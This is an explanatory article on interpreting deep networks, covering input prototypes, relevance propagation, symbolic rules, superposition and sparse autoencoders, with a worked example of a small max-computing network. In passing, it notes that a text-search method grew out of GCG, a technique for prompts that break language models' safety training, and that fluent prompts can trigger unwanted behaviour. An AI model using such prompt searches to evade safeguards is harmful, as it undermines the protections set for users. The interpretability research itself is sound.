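# Interpreting deep networks by input prototypes, relevance propagation and symbolic explanation

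## What does each of the three kinds of method try to find out?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that this is needed because developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A network can therefore do well for a bad reason. The paper mentions image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which a test score will not reveal if the test photographs also contain the fingers.

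Input prototype methods generate an input that represents a concept the network has learned. Relevance propagation takes a single output and works backwards through the network to divide it among the parts of the input. Symbolic explanation fits rules, formulas or programs to what the network does.

### A layered network, and a small example

A deep network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit outputs one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit that receives a1, a2 and so on thus computes

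a = max(0, w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b)

where the w's are its weights and b is its bias. Training sets these numbers: an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

A classifier's last layer produces one output score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as the amount of evidence for or against a class, such as "boat". The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input feature, giving the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

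All of this fits into a network small enough to check by hand, which comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, and which will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, neither of them negative, and three hidden units (units between input and output):

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x1 + x2)
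output = (h1 + h2 + h3) / 2

The weights into the hidden units are 1 or −1, the weights out of them are all 0.5, and the biases are zero. (Montavon and colleagues put one more max(0, ·) around the output. It changes nothing, because the half-sum is never negative.)

The network returns the larger of its two inputs, max(x1, x2). To see why, suppose x1 is at least as large as x2. Then h1 is x1 − x2, h2 is zero and h3 is x1 + x2, so the sum is 2·x1 and half of it is x1. The other case is the mirror image. Some worked values:

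| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

At (3, 2) the gradient is (1, 0), so a small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount, and a small change to x2 has no effect.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

This network's nine weights determine everything it does, and a patient reader could work out from them that it picks the larger input. In principle the same is true of any network, because its weights and biases fully determine the function it computes, but they are nearly useless to people as explanations.

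Size is the obvious obstacle. The image classifier AlexNet has 62 million parameters (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*). Two other obstacles appear even in the small network. First, a weight's contribution depends on the input. At (3, 2), the unit h2 outputs zero, so its weight of 0.5 towards the output could take any value without changing the result. At (1, 4), the same weight contributes 1.5 of the output of 4. Second, each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on–off patterns, each with its own linear formula.

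Quite different weights can also produce the same behaviour. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of numbers but not the outputs. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this swap as the most studied of several changes that preserve a network's function. Equivalent networks can even have different numbers of hidden units. For non-negative inputs, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) is again the larger of the two, so a network with two hidden units can compute the same function as one with three (at (3, 2) it adds 1 and 2). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks "functionally equivalent" if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations.

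In November 2026, researchers took up the question of whether a machine can read network weights that people cannot. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network, without any tools, and it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), the prompt in that experiment labelled what each input channel stood for. Ahmed removed that kind of help, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters without naming the classes or the dataset.

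In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model found a real pattern in the last layer that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles sat in different positions. The model still found the right group of four, but it named them according to the usual class order, so every name was wrong. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. These results come mostly from single runs of one model, but they suggest that it does the arithmetic correctly and guesses what the classes are from familiar datasets.

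Better tools help up to a point. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let GPT-6 Astra write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. It passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determine the answer, including questions about the highest value a six-layer ReLU network can reach over a range of inputs. It passed 65 of 126 on questions about a network's properties that were graded using real data it had not seen. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so this gap may not last. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, also found that results varied across network sizes and tasks. Leading models could already read small networks without running them, but none came close to repairing a language model as well as ordinary gradient-based fitting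 does.

The contrast in the first of these benchmarks points to a limit that better methods of reading weights will not remove. A network's weights determine what it would do with any input. But people usually want to know what it does with photographs, sentences or patient records, and that also depends on what those inputs are like.

### Three questions

Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpretation from explanation. They define an *interpretation* as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a class the network predicts, into a domain that a person can make sense of. Images and texts are such domains because people can view or read them, but the vectors of numbers that stand for words inside a language model are not. An *explanation* is the collection of features in such a domain that contributed to the decision on one given example. For the class "boat", an interpretation might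 be a generated picture that produces a very high boat score, and an explanation might be a heatmap over one photograph, marking the pixels that support "boat". Zhang and colleagues, however, treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing.

Interpretation in this sense leads to the first question of which input represents a given concept. A unit in the top layer outputs only a number, which doesn't show what the unit has learned. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible, and this input serves as a prototype of the learned concept. If the prototype for "fish" includes fingers, the unit may have learned to respond to fingers as well as fish.

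Montavon and colleagues show how this question turns into another one when the search for a prototype must stay near a particular input. The tighter the limit, the closer the prototype comes to that input, until the prototype carries no information. For a single example, it makes more sense to ask *which parts of this input produced this output?* Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to answer this, by giving each input feature a share of the output score, called its relevance.

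The gradient is easy to compute, but as Montavon and colleagues point out, it explains what would make an image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. At (3, 2), the small network's gradient with respect to x2 is zero, so a small change to x2 does not affect the output of 3. Yet x2 supplies two fifths of h3, the most active hidden unit. People can reasonably disagree about whether x2 should get any credit for the output, and much of the argument over relevance methods comes down to disagreements of this sort. The gradient also has a practical problem in deep networks. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a well-known image network, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

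The third question is *which rule does the network follow?* Possible answers include if-then rules, equations, automata and short programs. For the small network, one answer is "if x1 is at least x2, output x1; otherwise output x2". Such an answer can be true or false, unlike a prototype or a heatmap. Zhang and colleagues argue that explanations should ideally be logical rules of the form "if P, then Q", or something that can be turned into such rules. They consider a heatmap only an implicit explanation, because the viewer has to supply the statement "the network gave this answer because of that region".

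The rule gets every output right, but the network has no step that compares two numbers and selects one. It adds half of their difference to half of their sum. "The rule the network follows" can mean a rule that reproduces the outputs or a description of the steps that produce them. Networks that always give the same outputs share the first but may differ in the second. Montavon and colleagues say they seek a functional understanding and leave the inner workings aside, while Sharkey and colleagues want to find the mechanisms. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether a method works is about which of these it should provide.

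### Post-hoc methods, their scope and their honesty

All three families are post-hoc, meaning that they start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck model, in which every unit in one layer stands for a named concept such as wing colour. The training data must normally include labels for those concepts. Post-hoc methods need no such preparation, so they can be applied to existing networks. Their drawback is that ordinary training does not guarantee that a short, true description of the network exists.

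The families also differ in scope. A global method describes the network over its whole range of inputs, while a local one describes a single output. Activation maximization is global, and Samek and colleagues warn that its prototypes are of little use for understanding a specific example, such as one near the boundary between two classes. Relevance scores are local. Rules can be either, and Zhang and colleagues add a middle category for rules that hold in the neighbourhood of an example. One such method, anchors, looks for conditions under which the network's prediction almost always stays the same.

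Methods outside these three families include probes, sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activations. Probes are small classifiers that test whether a concept can be predicted from a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoders represent those activations with a few active features from a large dictionary.

Explanations from all three kinds of method can be judged on two largely independent qualities. An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. The full list of weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can read it. Zhang and colleagues allow something interpretable to be quite hard to read. By their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even if it overwhelms a developer.

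Written descriptions of activations show the opposite danger. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a passage of text and another to recover the activation from that text, rewarding the pair for a close match. The passages are fluent and informative, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that they also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the passages became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported detail. A different training signal, which models the whole range of activations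 that fit a description, kept the usefulness and slowed the growth of invented detail. A reader who has only the text still cannot tell which parts to believe.

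## How is an input generated to show what a unit has learned?

Activation maximization keeps a network's weights fixed and changes the input until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a target, such as a class score or a hidden unit, and freeze all the weights.
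2. Start from a random input. For an image network, this is a picture of pure noise.
3. Run the network and compute the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the input. For a picture, this gives one slope for every colour value of every pixel.
4. Move the input a small step in the direction of the gradient, then go back to step 3.

Each round replaces the input x with x + η·∂a/∂x, where a is the target's activation and η (eta) sets the step size. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does for the weights during training. Zhu and Cangelosi stop after 1,000 rounds. The resulting input may not give the highest possible activation, because each step uses only the gradient at the current input.

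In the small network, the output's gradient at (3, 2) is (1, 0). With steps of size 1 the search goes to (4, 2), (5, 2), (6, 2) and so on for ever, because the output has no upper limit. The usual cure is a regularizer that makes large inputs costly. It subtracts λ‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 the objective is

max(x1, x2) − 0.1·(x1² + x2²)

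As long as x1 is the larger input, the gradient of this objective is (1 − 0.2·x1, −0.2·x2). The search now moves from (3, 2) to (3.4, 1.6), then to (3.72, 1.28), and settles at the prototype (5, 0), where the gradient is zero. The penalty determines the size of x1 in the prototype. With λ = 0.05, the same search would end at (10, 0).

### Grey pictures and noise

For a classifier, Montavon and colleagues write the objective as

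log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(class | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class when it receives x. In image networks a value of zero usually stands for something close to mid-grey, so the penalty grows with every departure from grey. A pixel keeps its colour only where the gain in class probability outweighs the cost. The results are mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour in the places that matter most to the class. In the small network x2 vanished for the same reason, since it added nothing to the output and cost something.

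The penalty limits how far each pixel strays, but it does not require neighbouring pixels to form a plausible picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that the search tends to produce images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit nevertheless responds strongly. They consider these images closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Part of the cause is the network's design. Many image networks have layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, and these layers produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search adds to the picture in each round.

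The choice of what to maximize also affects the generated image. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A search can therefore raise the probability of "boat" by removing evidence for every other class, without adding anything that looks like a boat. Olah and colleagues obtained better images by maximizing the class score instead, though they note that the reason may simply be that the softmax is hard to optimize through.

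### Adding a model of real data

A more thorough remedy replaces the penalty on ‖x‖² with a model of what real inputs look like. Such a density model, which Montavon and colleagues call an "expert", assigns each input a density p(x), high for inputs that resemble the data and low for others. The objective becomes

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | class) plus a constant if both models are accurate. The prototype is then the most likely input for the class. For the boat class, this is a typical boat, whereas maximizing the earlier objective gives an input with extreme evidence of a boat.

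Good density models of photographs are hard to build. Generators, which produce realistic pictures without assigning them a density, offer another route. A generator G turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search for the best code y instead of the best pixels:

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

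The gradient passes from the target unit back through the picture and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to only 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The search can reach only pictures the generator can produce, and the results look almost real. The prototype for "lawn mower" contains grass, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the unit has learned to respond to the surroundings as well as the machine. Photographs of lawn mowers on grass could not settle whether the unit responds to both, because both are always present.

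But the generator has also learned from photographs. If it had seen many anglers with their catch, fingers in a prototype for "fish" might come from the generator rather than the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the overall structure of their images comes from the network under study, but their results also show some dependence on the generator. Image quality was best for CaffeNet, the network whose internal features the generator had learned to turn back into pictures. It was worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, whose design differs more, though the greater depth of these networks may also have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was, so a prototype's appearance does not indicate how well the search has worked.

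Montavon and colleagues compared three regularizers on a small three-layer network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. The simplest penalized distance from the digit's average image. The second was a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a density model that combines learned detectors for common patterns with a quadratic penalty. The third was a generator with a penalty on distance from the digit's average code. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the network's confidence was not a measure of prototype quality.

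Montavon and colleagues warn that a stronger model of the data is not always better. If the density model fits a dataset too closely, the search in effect maximizes p(x) alone, and the prototype can hide the faults the user wants to find.

Suppose that real inputs to the small network cluster around (3, 2), with the same variance v in both directions. Maximising the output plus the log density of this cluster gives a prototype at (3 + v, 2). A faulty network that returns x1 + x2 instead of the larger input has its prototype at (3 + v, 2 + v). With v = 1, the two prototypes are (4, 2) and (4, 3), and the fault is easy to see. With v = 0.01, they are (3.01, 2) and (3.01, 2.01), and both are practically at the centre of the data.

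How strongly to regularize the search depends on its purpose. For checking a network for faults, Montavon and colleagues consider a fairly crude density model enough, such as one that only favours natural colours. For learning about a concept from a network that already predicts it correctly, they advise a more accurate one, because a crude model allows prototypes far from any real example. Olah and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a spectrum from unregularized search to picking the best real examples from a dataset. Weak regularization avoids correlations that exist only in the data but produces images that have little to do with real use, while strong regularization produces realistic images but reintroduces those correlations.

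### Random changes and frequencies

The methods of Olah and colleagues fall in the middle of this spectrum and need no learned model of photographs. In each round they shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again before computing the gradient. The search then does little to strengthen a pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so much of the noise disappears. Earlier researchers had blurred the image after each round, which removes real edges along with the noise.

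In their other technique, Olah and colleagues adjust an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to very fine stripes, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. The search adjusts these amounts, after they are scaled so that every frequency carries equal energy. Olah and colleagues also separate the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. These changes alter the direction of steepest ascent, and therefore which of many peaks the search climbs, but not the set of possible images or their activations. They could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

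These techniques worked well on the networks of 2017 but poorly on later ones, especially vision transformers. Older image networks are mostly convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and passes information between every pair of them. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the older Fourier method to generate an image for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs.

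Their solution, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over the photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ (phi) is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into a picture. Fine noise cannot dominate the image because the high frequencies never receive more energy than they have in an average photograph. The method needs no λ, and it uses two random changes, cropping and added noise, instead of the earlier dozen or so.

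Fel and colleagues tested the MACO images on six other classifiers. For images generated from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the classifiers recognized the intended class in 64 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 61 percent for images from the older Fourier method. In an experiment with 174 people, the MACO images also helped participants predict a network's responses better than the older images did.

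There is still a trade-off between how strongly an image excites a unit and how natural the image is. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise, the class score on FlexiViT rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further away from real photographs by both of their measures. They also acknowledge that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a spurious feature, and would then do worse on their tests. Such an image would also do worse if judged by whether other classifiers recognize it, since they would fail to recognize a quirk specific to one network.

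### Prototypes from vision transformers since 2025

Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier search to three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, for class scores and for channels in hidden layers (a channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions). All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi, who judged the images by eye, attributed this difference to the exchange of information across the whole image.

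In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units of a feature layer that contributed most to a given prediction, used MACO to generate an image that excites all six, and checked whether the classifier gave this image the same class. The convolutional network ResNet-50 did so for 92 percent of the images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11 percent. When they took the six features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the transformer's activations, its figure rose to 99 percent. The same change lowered ResNet-50's figure to 83 percent.

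Fel and colleagues had generated images from a transformer without a sparse autoencoder, for both hidden channels and class scores, but they tested recognition only on the class-score images. A class score combines many features that point to one class, whereas a single unit inside a transformer may take part in many unrelated features, the explanation Yamauchi and colleagues favour. If so, better image search alone will not help much with hidden units, and the choice of target deserves as much care as the choice of regularizer.

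Sparse autoencoder features have become common targets for this reason. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximized one such feature of a ResNet-18 network. Round shapes emerged from the noise, and the final image had the texture of a golf ball. When Flovik edited the network's weights to strengthen the feature, the network's prediction for a picture of both a church and a golf ball changed from "church" to "golf ball", so the feature's effect matched the name that the prototype suggested.

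*VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its features inside the network have the same distribution as those of real images, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. It gives more weight to the features most relevant to the unit under study. The method also works on vision transformers, and its evaluation includes a user study. Given the trade-off, it should be less prone to unnatural images than maximization, but also less likely to reveal what a network does with unusual inputs.

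### Several prototypes for one unit

The search in the small network ended at (5, 0) because it started from a point where x1 was larger. If it starts from (1, 4), it ends at (0, 5). Both prototypes reach the same value, an output of 5 minus a penalty of 2.5. A user who sees only (5, 0) would conclude that the network responds only to x1 and would miss half of the concept.

Class concepts have the same structure on a larger scale. A dog classifier should recognize both close-ups of faces and side views of whole dogs, and no single picture can represent both. In 2016, Nguyen and others tried starting the search from varied real images so that each search would reach a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues report that this had limited success. They instead generate several images at once and add a diversity term to the objective, which penalizes the images for being similar in style.

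In the small network, similarity can be the cosine of the angle between two prototypes. It is 1 for two copies of (5, 0) and 0 for (5, 0) and (0, 5). The second pair, which covers both cases, therefore scores higher, however small the weight of the diversity term.

A diversity term, which pushes the generated images to differ from one another, can correct a wrong first impression of a unit. One unit's prototype showed eyes and downward curves, and seemed to represent the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Real examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the diversity term sometimes introduces details that have nothing to do with the unit.

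Even a complete set of prototypes leaves some questions unanswered. The table lists the prototypes of several functions of two non-negative inputs, again with λ = 0.1, and each function's value at an ordinary input.

| Function | Prototypes | Value at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output: the larger of x1 and x2 | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 2 |
| x1 alone | (5, 0) | 2 |
| Hidden unit h1 | (5, 0) | 0 |
| h1 + h2: the difference between x1 and x2 | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 0 |
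| Hidden unit h3 | (5, 5) | 4 |

A second prototype distinguishes the network's output from "x1 alone" and from h1, but not from the difference between the inputs, which has the same two prototypes and the same value of 5 at each. The two functions differ at inputs such as (2, 2), where neither peaks.

The search for an input that activates h1 can also fail. At (1, 4), h1 is switched off, so its gradient is zero and only the penalty changes the input. The search then shrinks the input to (0, 0), which does not reveal what h1 responds to.

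### Pictures for regions of the brain

Activation maximization works on any model that has a gradient, including a model of the brain. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied it to the human visual system in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They ran film clips through an image network, Inception V3, and used its activations to predict the brain activity that functional MRI had recorded while people watched the same clips. They then treated the prediction formula as one more layer of the network and searched for images that maximize the predicted response of a small piece of cortex or a whole region.

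Images for areas known to respond to faces contained eyes and mouths, and images for areas that respond to scenes contained buildings and streets. Shinkle and Lescroart then showed images for five regions to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions, although the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. Images based on the average prediction for four people also raised activity in the targeted regions of four others. Few people were tested, but the test was demanding because the images had to activate the brain itself, not only the model that produced them.

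### Searching for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A search can adjust a pixel's color slightly, but it can only replace one token with another. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, which a search can adjust gradually. However, the resulting vectors usually match no token, and Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing them with the nearest real tokens can leave the unit's activation low.

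Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps to real tokens and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on prompts that break a language model's safety training. For a prompt t, EPO maximizes

f(t) − λ·(average cross-entropy of t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation. Cross-entropy measures how unexpected each token is to a language model that has read the tokens before it, so fluent text has a low value. The search runs as follows.

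1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient for every possible token at every position. A single backward pass thus estimates the effect of every possible replacement.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position, and make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a random choice from this shortlist.
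4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of λ.

Step 4 matters because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Thompson and colleagues repeat the cycle 300 times, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Every 30 cycles, they discard all prompts but one so that the search can leave a dead end.

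The eight values of λ produce a series of prompts ranging from fluent to strongly activating. One target was the model's tendency to continue with the word "dog", which was not allowed in the prompt. With the readable prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", the model's raw score for "dog" was about 1 higher than its score for the next most likely token. With a garbled string that began with "canine reading", the difference was 4.6.

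Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B. It responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and the search found that combinations such as "ie for example" also excited it strongly. Generated prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages of similar fluency from 500 million tokens of training text. But the best activation in each of 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and below about 5 the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so a single run could easily have been misleading. One reason some runs end with low activations is that EPO changes one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either alone makes the text worse, so the search never changes both.

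Two later methods address such dead ends. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) interrupt EPO every 15 rounds, keep the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most and a few others, and let a second language model rewrite the rest. They tested this on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma and Llama models. Within the range of cross-entropy normal for human writing, the method reached higher activations than plain EPO on 60 percent of the features, and higher than the best examples from a text corpus on 97 percent. It also beat prompts the language model GPT-4o wrote from the feature's description and top examples on 99 percent. Some generated prompts corrected a feature's published description. One feature with a misleading description responded mostly to the number "1".

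In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well the gradient ranks candidate replacements. Among the candidates that GCG drew from its shortlist, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the largest gains. ADAPT relies less on the gradient. It first builds prompts token by token from likely continuations and keeps those with the highest activation. It then alternates between replacements ranked highly by the gradient and replacements that are likely under the language model. It develops three groups of prompts separately so that variants of one prompt do not crowd out the rest. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent and than EPO on 79 percent.

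The two papers rank the older methods differently. EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of features in the tests by Graham and colleagues, but GCG beat EPO on 63 percent in those by Cardoso and colleagues. The results differ because Graham and colleagues accept only reasonably fluent text, which GCG seldom produces, while Cardoso and colleagues compare activations regardless of fluency.

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, and stronger penalties lowered the activation. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly the prompts showed what each feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference. Prompts with higher activation were generally clearer (a correlation of 0.65), whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found no such link for images. Perhaps text needs less regularization because even a garbled prompt consists of tokens that a person can read, while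 a noisy image may contain nothing a person can recognize. Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because a fluent input that triggers unwanted behaviour is more likely to occur when people use the model.

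## Does one unit stand for one concept?

A prototype is useful only if a picture or a sentence can convey what the unit responds to. In the small network, h3 = x1 + x2 responds to x1 alone and to x2 alone, and its prototype, (5, 5), contains both. If x1 measured how much an image looks like a cat and x2 how much it looks like a car, the prototype would show a cat and a car together, and a viewer could not tell whether the unit requires both or responds to either. Whether h3 stands for one concept or two also depends on how people describe it. Someone who thinks of cats and cars as unrelated would count two, while someone who noticed that the unit computes a sum would count one.

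### Polysemantic units and superposition

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, a unit of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Sharkey and colleagues, much early work on single units followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups reported polysemantic units in artificial networks, and neuroscientists had already found such cells in brains. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, turned out to be polysemantic too.

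The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units represents several unrelated concepts with the same unit. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic researchers studied this in a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

A smaller case shows how sharing can work. Let a layer of two units represent three concepts by these pairs of activations:

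A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The pairs, drawn as arrows, have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair and adds the products. If only A is present, the checks give 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative results into zero. The two units thus store three concepts without error if the concepts occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give only 0.5. If all three occur, the activations cancel to (0, 0). Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

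The prototype of the first unit in this layer would show only A, even though B and C also change the unit's activation. According to the theory, many groupings would work almost equally well in a real network. Which concepts share a unit is therefore largely accidental, and studying units one by one reveals little.

### From neurons to learned features

Work on language models seemed to confirm this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Neurons fired on many unrelated inputs, automated explanations of them often fitted poorly, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) also found that a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset they searched for examples.

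This can happen in the small network. In a dataset where x2 is always close to zero, the inputs that excite h3 most all have a high x1, so h3 looks like a detector for x1. In a dataset where x1 is close to zero, h3 looks like a detector for x2. Each explanation fits its own dataset perfectly. A prototype generated with weak regularization can avoid this problem.

Two projects from 2023 measured how hard individual neurons are to interpret. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron received a 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. However, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters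 and found that many neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens.

Sparse autoencoders were the main response. If a layer mixes many concepts in few units, a second network might separate them again. It turns the layer's activations a into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild a from f:

f = max(0, E·a + b)
â = D·f + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and â is the reconstructed activations. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ·(sum of all features). The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero. Each feature's column of D is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. For the layer with three concepts, a sparse autoencoder could learn A, B and C as three separate features. A search can then maximize a feature just as it would a neuron.

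### The misread evidence

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Its author, Nick Cammarata, worked on some of the early studies at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 percent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in the larger versions covered particular kinds of car.

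He also re-examined the unit for cats and cars in the original network and concluded that it detects a V shape. Gao (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article on the essay, that flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the water jets of a fireboat also excite the unit, while balls, wheels and other round things suppress it. Since "V shape" also covers flames and water jets, it isn't just a label made up to fit cats and cars.

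Part of the old error came from activation maximization. Gao explains that the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that a search for the strongest response also picks up whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team made the search follow the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses a unit as well as what excites it.

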